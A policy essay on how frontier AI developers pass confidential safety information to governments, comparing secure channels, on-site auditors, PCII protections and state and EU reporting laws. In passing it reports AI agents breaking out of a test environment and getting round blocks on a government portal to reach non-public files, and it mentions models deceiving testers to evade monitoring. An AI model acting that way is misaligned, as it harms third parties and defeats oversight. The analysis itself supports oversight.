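# Sharing confidential AI safety information with governments: secure channels and on-site auditors bound by non-disclosure agreements

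## What governments need to know and why companies keep it confidential

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are and publish only part of it. A government that wants to judge the risks for itself has two main ways to draw on the rest without making it public. The company can send the material to officials through a secure channel, or an outside auditor can examine it at the company under a non-disclosure agreement and report a conclusion.

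A case from April 2026 shows the problem that secure channels and on-site auditors address. Anthropic found in testing that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier Anthropic model on flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, more than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no fix.

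People who run hospital networks and power grids needed to know this, but publishing the details would have helped anyone who wanted to attack those systems. Anthropic therefore told different people different amounts. Software maintainers got reports on flaws in their own code. The public got a general account, with cryptographic hashes in place of many of the details. (A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the content, but once the document is released, readers can use the hash to check that nobody has changed the document since the hash was published.) Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco got access to the model itself for defensive work, under a programme announced in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Senior US officials got a briefing on the model's full capabilities before any external release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative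 raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The discussions included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models under agreements with developers.

The officials used the information. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reported that in early May Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on defending their systems against such models. But governments also attack networks, and Nextgov/FCW noted that US agencies already stockpile ways of breaking into software. A company that tells a government about a software flaw therefore cannot assume that every official who learns of it wants it fixed.

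### The information and what a leak would do

Evaluation results record what a model could do under test, for instance whether it could break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, lists many ways a government can use these results, including checking whether the electricity grid's computers need hardening, ordering tests of similar models to see how far the capability has spread, asking DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and warning allies. These measures take time, and they work only while hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Hostile actors who see a leaked result learn that the capability exists and have a reason to steal the model. In biology, they can also learn from a detailed result which steps towards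 a weapon the model can supply.

An incident report describes an event in which an AI system did harm or came close to it. A government can use it to warn other possible victims, look for the same intrusion elsewhere and ask whether rival models behave the same way. If the report leaks before the victim has fixed the vulnerability, others can learn from it how to break in. After the fix, a leak mainly harms the company's reputation.

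The evidence behind an incident report is often a transcript, which records one run of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools), including its actions and often its written reasoning. A transcript can show investigators whether the agent was blocked, what it tried next and whether anyone had told it to do so. Transcripts are therefore far better evidence than a company's summary, but they are also far more awkward to hand over, because a single one may contain working attack code, customers' data, the addresses of other people's systems and parts of the developer's own software. Rivals could also train their models on the reasoning.

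Training details are useful before there is a model to test. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines them individually. If officials know when a training run will end, a testing institute can keep staff free to test the model. Scaling laws link a model's performance to the resources spent on it, so the length of the run, computing power, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion. Officials can check these figures against each other and ask about any mismatch. Competitors would use the same information to estimate release dates and costs. Details of how the company watches for dangerous behaviour in training and in use let officials judge whether it would notice trouble, but people seeking to misuse the model would study them for gaps.

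Descriptions of security measures let a government judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model, and where the company needs help, but they would also help a thief. Belfield suggests that the company publicly state only that its security is sufficient, and tell its home government which level it meets on the five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, and the measures it uses to reach that level. He is less convinced about hiding the location of large computing clusters, since satellite images already show the power supply of many sites.

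Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that are set by training. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to strip out its safeguards, and no one can recall a stolen copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that China could quickly adapt stolen American models to its own ends. Governments seldom need their own copy, because testing requires little more than access to a working model. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

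### Four reasons for confidentiality

Companies tend to present their reasons for secrecy together, but it is useful to consider them separately because they justify withholding information from different people and for different lengths of time.

Trade secrets are valuable because competitors lack them, which is only a weak reason to withhold a training method from officials who can keep it secret. Belfield adds that telling a government, rather than privately telling a select group of competitors, should raise no problem under competition law. But a government may also be the company's customer or its opponent in court. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that a judge had blocked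 the label while the case continued. A company in that position will reasonably ask which officials will read what it sends.

The Mythos flaws were kept confidential because disclosing them could endanger the public, and in cases like that the reason for secrecy is temporary. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the documents behind their hashes once the disclosure process for each flaw had ended, at most 135 days after reporting it to the affected party. There is no similar date after which a method for making a pathogen more dangerous can be safely published. Secrecy has drawbacks even when the public is at risk. CSET accepts that a government may want to keep frontier capabilities ambiguous for a while, but argues that openness lets civil society respond and that too much official secrecy creates mistrust between countries.

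Keeping a company's security measures confidential also protects the public, since a stolen model can hurt people who have never dealt with its developer. This reason for confidentiality lasts as long as the defences stay in use. It applies much more to the details of the defences than to the result of an inspection, because an attacker learns a great deal from a diagram of the network and next to nothing from a statement that the network passed.

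Companies also keep information confidential because disclosing it could provide evidence for a lawsuit, a fine or a prosecution. Training data are the standard example. Companies describe their datasets as commercially sensitive, and Belfield records the allegation that openness would also reveal copyrighted material and give evidence to the people suing them. The law entitles a company to keep trade secrets but not to hide evidence that it broke the law, and the people kept uninformed may be the regulator or the injured party, who have the best claim to know. This reason, like fear of embarrassment, can therefore protect the company at the public's expense, whereas the other three protect something in which the public also has a stake.

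Companies have a serious argument for confidentiality. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Some legal risks also fall on well-meaning people. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives the example of a tester who may commit a crime by getting a model to work out classified nuclear information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties for it. Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a company from liability arising from its report. This seems fair if the shield covers only the act of reporting,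 but if it also covered the underlying harm, companies could escape liability for their worst cases by reporting them.

### Two routes to the same information

A secure channel is an agreed, protected way for a company to pass confidential information to named officials, with rules on who may read, keep and forward it. The agreement matters as much as the encryption, because both sides settle these rules beforehand and don't have to negotiate them during an emergency. In the United States, the Commerce Department has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. Developers therefore know whom to approach, but a contact point becomes a secure channel only once the rules are in place.

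An on-site auditor is an independent assessor who examines a company's records, systems or staff practices on its premises. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing information received in confidence, apart from stated exceptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper suggests that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive NDA. It compares this with the ordinary business practice of showing financial records to auditors and possible buyers, and hiring testers to try to break into company networks.

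A secure channel gives the government the information itself. Officials can reread it when a new question comes up and compare it with intelligence that no company or auditor may see, but their copy also creates a second place from which someone can steal it. An on-site audit can leave the information at the company and give the government an auditor's judgement instead. The value of that judgement depends on the auditor's skill, independence and access.

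### From the proposals of 2024 to the incidents of 2026

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that AI developers report three kinds of information: details of development and deployment, risks and harms, and measures against those risks and harms. Only governments would receive the first kind. The other two would also go to independent experts and to other developers that file their own reports. A developer could tell some agencies and not others about a dangerous capability. The officials receiving reports would need good information security, technical competence, the authority to act, and independence. The hardest practical question, which the proposal left open, is whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold.

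The same year, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. They would do so "as appropriate", which left the judgement to them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, proposed a single coordinator inside the US government to receive reports and pass them to agencies able to respond. In its worked example, a developer discovers before release that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and reports this to the coordinator. CISA checks the finding, agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws for patching, and a hostile state that builds an equivalent model a year later achieves little with it. Anthropic followed a similar course in April 2026, but decided for itself whom to brief and which organisations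 would get the model.

In the other incidents of 2026, the developer's own systems did the damage. OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending during an internal test got round repeated blocks on an Australian government health statistics portal and reached non-public files. OpenAI noticed in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, when it wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). The message did not give officials enough information. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what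 the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September.

The four reasons are hard to tell apart in this case. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before its email validating and investigating the facts. OpenAI's publication rules also put cases that affect third parties on a slower track for security. Security is a sound reason to keep an unfixed vulnerability from the public, but not from the portal's owner, who has to fix it. OpenAI also faced legal exposure, since an Australian taskforce is examining whether the breach was a crime. None of this proves that legal caution caused the delay, but outsiders had no way to rule it out. With a channel agreed in advance, OpenAI would at least not have had to rely on the mailbox.

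Since then the US government has moved on both routes, though not always in ways that build trust. CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request bears directly on the independence that Kolt and colleagues wanted in a recipient. In December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

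## Setting up a secure channel to a government body

Before a company uses a secure channel, it and the government have to agree on who receives reports, what prompts a report, what it contains, how it is sent and what happens to the copy afterwards. They also need legal protections, because encryption does not prevent disclosure under a public-records request. The United States already runs a similar channel, the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme, through which operators of power grids, hospitals and similar systems can tell CISA about their weak points in confidence. The programme's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024), cover most of the steps below.

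### Choosing the recipient

A government can open one intake office for all reports or have specialist agencies receive reports in their own fields. The 2024 coordinated-disclosure proposal favoured a single office. People who don't know whom to tell would have somewhere to go, companies would deal with one agency instead of many, and the office could improve a standard form over time. The proposal put the cost at about $8 million a year, for 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better placed to receive reports in their own fields. Their staff can understand a report without help, and fewer people see it before it reaches them.

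A government can combine the two arrangements. In the 2024 proposal, the central office passes each report to a lead agency, such as the health department for biological weapons or CISA for cyberattacks, and keeps cases that no agency covers, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers. A company with an urgent warning could still call the specialists directly. This seems better than either arrangement alone, although the handover takes time. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. In a fusion center, analysts from several agencies work on the same material together, which shortens the handover.

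The recipient's other roles also matter. Companies have less to fear from NIST because it is not a regulator, while CISA has more experience passing warnings to industry. In the US, CAISI is currently the contact point for testing. But the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the executive order that President Trump signed in June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

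Staffing the office is harder than choosing the agency. It needs people with security clearances and people who can interpret AI evaluations, but few people meet both requirements. Those who know most about evaluations have often worked for AI companies, which can disqualify them in officials' eyes. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the top job at CAISI after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. The office could ease the shortage by borrowing staff. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on developers for money.

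If the office has to choose between technical expertise and a security clearance, the person who opens the report should have the technical expertise. An intake officer who can't tell a serious result from a trivial one will forward either everything or nothing. Most of what companies send is confidential but not classified, and the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) rules require only background checks, where practicable, which officials can waive in an emergency. Cleared colleagues can then compare the report with intelligence.

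### Deciding what triggers a report

A report can fall due on a date, after an incident, or when a model crosses a capability threshold. Fixed dates are easy to check, but the report may come too late. A threshold catches the danger sooner, provided that everyone measures it in the same way. Experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal said existing definitions were too vague. According to the proposal, one reader might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. The Frontier Model Forum wants triggers tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, because broad triggers produce trivial reports that make the serious ones harder to find. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing.

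Several interviewees said that thresholds also have a weakness, because danger can build up through many small gains that each stay below the threshold. A short quarterly report would pick this up, so a good channel probably needs both scheduled reports and reports triggered by a threshold.

The NSA's threshold under the June order is classified. This makes it harder for a company to keep a model just below the threshold, but it also means an honest company can't tell when a model has crossed it. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies, so in practice the trigger is the company's decision to ask.

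Deadlines work best in two stages, with a bare notice due within a day or two and the analysis later. This avoids setting a deadline that assumes a finished analysis, which the Frontier Model Forum warns produces unreliable reports or puts unrealistic burdens on companies. US agencies must report their own computer incidents within an hour, and a 2022 law provides for a 72-hour deadline for critical infrastructure. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have spent weeks validating the facts of the Australian intrusion before sending its first message.

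### Agreeing on a form

The form in the 2024 proposal names the developer and model, marks how sensitive the report is, and lists every dangerous-capability evaluation with its result, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's architecture, datasets and training methods because rivals would want to steal them. Kolt and colleagues would give governments descriptions of all three. The disagreement is mostly about purpose. A description of the training data might help an agency predict the next generation of models, but it is no use to an agency that has to protect the electricity grid next week. The training details can go in a separate scheduled report with fewer readers.

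One advantage of a fixed form over a letter is that readers can see when a box is empty. A careful writer can leave an awkward test out of a letter without anyone noticing.

### Sending the report and confirming receipt

The company and the government body both have to prove who they are. The company can add a digital signature to its report, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The 2024 proposal would give signatures to trusted reporters so that their reports are handled first. The company should encrypt the report for named officials rather than a shared mailbox, and exchange keys with them in person. It should also confirm any unusual request by calling a number it already has, because posing as an official who needs a missing appendix is easier than breaking the encryption.

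The choice of medium depends on how much harm a copy could do.

| Medium | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted portal | Works at any hour, carries a fixed form, logs every reader | Creates a government copy, and a store of many companies' reports attracts thieves |
| Oral briefing | Leaves little to steal, and officials can ask questions at once | People's notes differ, and there is no full text to return to |
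| Reading room at the company | Officials can see whole transcripts while the company keeps the only copy | Slow, hard to compare with other material, and the company sees what interests officials |
| Classified network | Officials can set the report beside intelligence | Few company engineers can log in, so answers may not reach the people who could fix the problem |

For most findings, a company can send the notice through a portal and let officials read the transcripts in a reading room. The PCII programme also accepts oral reports if the company follows up with a written statement and a record of what it told officials. Classified networks suit the few results that involve state secrets, such as nuclear weapons design. NIST notes that CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments.

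PCII staff must acknowledge a submission within 30 calendar days and give it a tracking number that stays with it. An AI channel should also assign tracking numbers, but it should acknowledge submissions much faster. Software can send a receipt immediately and a duty officer can reply within hours. If neither happens, the company should know whom to phone. The receipt also protects the company by proving when it reported.

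### Triage, copies and deletion

Officials then have to decide which reports need action. The 2024 proposal suggested adapting the method CISA uses for software flaws. Staff answer set questions, such as how the flaw is likely to affect the public and how easily someone could exploit it, and the answers lead to an instruction such as "track" or "act". Junior staff can use this method at night, but experts are better at judging unfamiliar dangers, so it needs a way to refer unusual cases to them. Triage also only helps if someone can act on the result, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that governments should build their capacity to respond while they impose reporting duties. CISA (2025) set a useful precedent with a playbook for the voluntary sharing of AI security incidents, which outlines what the agency will do with the information it receives.

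The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) rules let officials copy a document only as far as their duties require. Every copy must carry the same markings as the original, and a database records each receipt, transfer and destruction. A stricter channel could make reports view-only and forward only summaries. That would reduce leaks, but it would also leave fewer analysts able to notice that three companies had reported the same thing.

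PCII protection has no expiry date and lasts until the company gives it up or officials find that the information was already public when they received it. Deleting the information on a fixed date limits what a later break-in can expose, but prevents officials from comparing a new model with an old one. A reasonable compromise is for officials to delete attack details and transcripts once the flaw has a fix, and to keep the summary and a hash of the deleted material. Laws on government records may forbid early destruction, so the company should get the retention schedule in writing before it sends anything.

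### The legal protections

In the United States, anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency, and perhaps a court, has to agree that the exemption applies. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme offers companies more certainty. A company sends its information to the programme office with a statement that it expects protection and a signed certificate that the information is not customarily public. Once they receive it, officials must treat the information as exempt from FOIA and its state and local equivalents. If they find the paperwork defective, they have 30 days to tell the company, which then has 30 days to correct it. An official who knowingly discloses protected information without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and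 dismissal.

The programme also limits what the government may do with the information. Agencies may not use it for any "collateral regulatory purposes" without the written consent of both the programme manager and the company. The eCFR's *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII* still included this ban in June 2026. No one may use the information directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. However, prosecutors can use it, and Congress and its auditors can see it.

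The ban on use in lawsuits goes too far to serve as a model for AI. It extends to the company's own drafts and copies, including evaluations it prepared and submitted. A company could therefore submit a damaging test result early to try to keep it from people its model had injured. An AI channel should protect the report but leave the company's underlying records open to courts in the usual way.

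The PCII rules limit agencies to the purposes of the underlying Act but do not mention procurement. An AI developer would want an explicit limit on using its information in purchasing decisions. Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while still in court with the Pentagon, according to Tom's Hardware, so the Pentagon could have used information sent to CAISI against the company. A total ban would be odd, since an agency about to buy a dangerous product ought to know about the danger. The contract could let agencies share safety warnings and require purchasing officials to ask the company directly for anything more. The agreement under which Frontier Model Forum members share information with one another is simpler. It lists the permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and evaluations, and prohibits all others.

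### Passing material on

Under PCII, federal officials can share information with one another for purposes such as protecting infrastructure, and with contractors whose employees sign individual NDAs. State and local governments cannot pass it on without the company's written consent. Officials may use it to prepare public warnings if they hide the company's identity.

This scheme makes it hard to share reports with allied governments. The rules mention foreign governments only in connection with criminal investigations, so a US official would probably need the company's consent to show a report to a British colleague. The company could report to both governments itself, but its home government may object. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported in September that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new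 models from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until US officials had tested them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the US framework for pre-release testing rules out sharing models with foreign governments. The company and its home government should agree on rules for sharing with allies before the first report, ideally including a list of allied bodies that may read the summary without further permission.

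The channel's rules should be public, even though the reports are not. The June order called for a voluntary framework that would include confidentiality and non-disclosure terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government told an advocacy group in October that the seven-page framework and every related record it had found were exempt from FOIA. For the framework, it cited exemptions for classified material, material protected by another law, and privileged internal documents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the reviews or say who took part. The government may have good reasons to hide a capability threshold. But an attacker would probably gain little from reading a clause on who may use a report in court, and outsiders need that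 clause to judge whether the protections are too weak or too generous.

### Whether AI safety information qualifies for PCII

Some confidential AI safety information falls within the programme, which covers non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The programme expressly includes potential attacks and assessments of how well a system could resist them. A finding that a model can break into the controls of a water utility would fit well.

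The case is weaker for a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because a pathogen threatens public health but not necessarily any particular infrastructure. A transcript in which a model deceives its testers would hardly qualify. The company's own security measures would qualify only if its systems are themselves critical infrastructure, which is unsettled. ARI (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, assesses AI against the government's criteria for a critical infrastructure sector and urges the president to designate it as one. The proposed sector would include model weights and the systems that developers use for evaluation and alignment, according to CyberScoop. Designation would strengthen a company's claim, although the legal definition of critical infrastructure depends on how vital a system is and does not require it to be in a designated sector.

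To be protected, a report must also go to the PCII office or to a designee of its manager, so a company that writes only to CAISI gets no PCII protection, even if its report fits the definition. The existing rules let the manager designate an employee of another federal agency and declare whole categories of infrastructure information protected on receipt. CISA could therefore appoint someone at CAISI and make reports of cyberattack capabilities a protected category without a new law. Biological and loss-of-control findings would still need legislation or a contract. The 2024 proposal pointed to information-sharing agreements like those the Department of Homeland Security uses, in which the government promises how it will store, use and release what it receives.

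### Which gaps of 2024 have closed

The 2024 proposal found that four things discouraged people from reporting dangerous capabilities to the US government: there was no obvious office to tell, companies feared leaks, some test results could expose the tester to prosecution, and the law did not protect employees or contractors who spoke up.

The lack of a government office to contact is largely solved for the big developers. By May 2026 every major US frontier developer had agreed to let CAISI test its models, although CAISI still had no permanent basis in law. CAISI is less useful to an independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability, because its role is to deal with industry. The June order partly addresses the fear of leaks by making government access to models subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, but the terms are secret. The order does not help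 testers who get a model to work out classified information, or whistleblowers, though California has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026.

The proposal also described wider gaps in coordination and defence. It described the legal basis of the reporting duty President Biden imposed by executive order as doubtful, and recommended that Congress pass a stronger one. Instead, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes, and the framework that followed in 2026 is voluntary. The gap in defence has narrowed for cyberattacks, since the June order creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes, but the order creates nothing similar for biological weapons or loss of control.

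### What encryption cannot prove

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a report in transit, and a signature shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it since. Neither shows whether the report is true or whether the company left out its worst result. Under PCII, the company certifies that the information is not customarily public, not that it is accurate, and the rules presume that submissions are made in good faith.

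Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US agency is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the limits on using Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) do not prevent prosecution. This should deter a company from inventing a test or denying an intrusion it knows about. It deters much less when the company chooses which true statements to share or offers an opinion such as "we consider the risk low". If the channel is voluntary, the company takes even less legal risk by saying nothing.

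Penalties also cannot make a company report what it does not know. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 2.5% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.975 to the power of 20). The company can then truthfully report 20 failures, even though an attacker who tries 500 times will probably succeed about a dozen times.

Follow-up questions help with this kind of report. An official who asks how many attempts the company made, who chose that number and whether anyone tried a different method will see how little 20 failures prove. A specific question also forces a company that left out an inconvenient fact to either disclose it or commit a crime. In the Australian case, too, officials learned what OpenAI's email had left out only through a briefing. But officials have to know what to ask, and the answers come from the same company. A government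 can check claims about capabilities by testing the model directly, but to check claims about past incidents or security practices, someone has to look at the company's records.

### A sample report

The following first notice is fictional. In it, a developer called Northmere has found that its unreleased model N4 can take over the controls of a simulated water utility. The report assumes an intake office with a PCII designee.

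| Item | What goes in | What stays at Northmere | Who reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Northmere, signed by its head of security, 3 December, 14:10. Full analysis due 10 December | Names of the testers | Intake office |
| Model | N4, internal version 1127, not released | Weights, architecture, training data and methods | Intake office, CISA |
| Finding | N4 got from an office computer to the pump controls without human help | Attack code. The makers of the affected software get details of the flaws separately | Intake office, CISA |
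| Evidence | 7 successes in 60 runs. The 60 include 11 that testers stopped early | Transcripts of all 60 runs, open to two named officials in a reading room | Intake office, CISA |
| Not tested | Real pump controllers, other industries, the model with its release safeguards on | Nothing | Intake office, CISA |
| Measures taken | Access cut to 12 staff, release postponed | Layout of the internal network | Intake office |
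| Help wanted | A test on real controllers and a warning to utilities | Nothing | CISA. Utilities get a warning that does not name Northmere |
| Record check | Hash of the complete run log | The log | Intake office |
| Handling | PCII statement. No use in procurement. UK AISI may read the finding. Delete the evidence entry 90 days after a fix | Legal advice | Everyone who receives any part |

The hash would expose any later edit to the log, but it cannot show that the log was complete on 3 December. The entry for what Northmere has not tested puts the company on record. If Northmere had tried N4 on real controllers, that entry would be a false statement, whereas it would be very hard to punish the company for leaving the subject out of its report.

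## How existing reporting channels work and where they have failed

Suppose Northmere, the invented developer in the sample report, were real and had discovered in December 2026 that its unreleased model can take over a water utility. No federal AI law would require it to tell anyone. It would have to send California a summary of its risk assessment, perhaps three months later, and it would have to give the European Union a full report only when it put the model on the market there. Officials would find out sooner only if Northmere chose to tell them under a voluntary agreement.

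### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, created two channels to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One takes incident reports from any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The other takes confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its own models, and only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have to send them.

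An incident report needs little more than the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason it qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The weak point in California's rules is their definition of a reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's model, the company would therefore not have to tell California unless someone was killed or injured as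 a result. An incident that causes no harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this. The deception must also "materially" increase catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgement first.

Officials could learn more from the summaries of internal use, because developers often run their strongest models in-house before anyone else sees them. Companies must submit these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Confidentiality is reasonable in exchange for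 candour, but the final text doesn't require a company to tell officials anything that it would not have told the public.

Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The office may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not expressly allow it to forward the summaries, so a warning in one of them could go no further than the office. Cal OES lists the submission duty on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that the first readers are cybersecurity staff.

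The act gives the office no power to demand documents, enter premises or test a model. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no penalty under the act for ignoring it.

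The act also does not apply wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing agreement bars a company from revealing a result, the company could argue that it is also barred from telling California. Outsiders cannot judge how strong that argument is, because the federal agreements are not public. They also cannot tell how much companies send to California, since the office's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027.

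### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's definitions, including the gap for stolen weights, but the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a 72-hour deadline that starts as soon as the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. When the deadline starts may matter more than its length. In California, a company can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is complete. A developer that wants to send its summaries of internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement.

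Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and renew it every two years. The statement must name three people the office can call at short notice. The developers also pay the office's running costs, so its budget should be steadier than one that depends on yearly appropriations.

The office cannot inspect a company. It can write rules requiring further reports, including information after an incident, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is the closest thing it has to a power to ask follow-up questions. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

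The confidentiality clause seems to cite the wrong section. It exempts incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, along with reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of internal use is in section 1422. The office could probably still withhold the summaries under the general exemption for trade secrets, and a separate clause protects anything it forwards to another agency. But a cautious company lawyer might advise saying less in the summaries until the legislature corrects the citation.

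### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Unlike both state laws, the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives the recipient, the European Commission's AI Office, real power to check what it receives. The Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

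Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for the first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies to theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks.

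Signatories also give the AI Office a safety and security report, generally unredacted, on each new model by the time it goes on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

The Act's confidentiality article protects trade secrets and source code. It requires officials to request only the information they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it. The article has exceptions, including for inspections and for criminal or administrative proceedings, so a company cannot be sure its report won't be used in an enforcement case.

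Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints, restrict a model's access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for answering a formal request incompletely, such as by leaving out its worst result, even if everything the company says is true. American prosecutors would find it hard to punish that omission under false-statements law.

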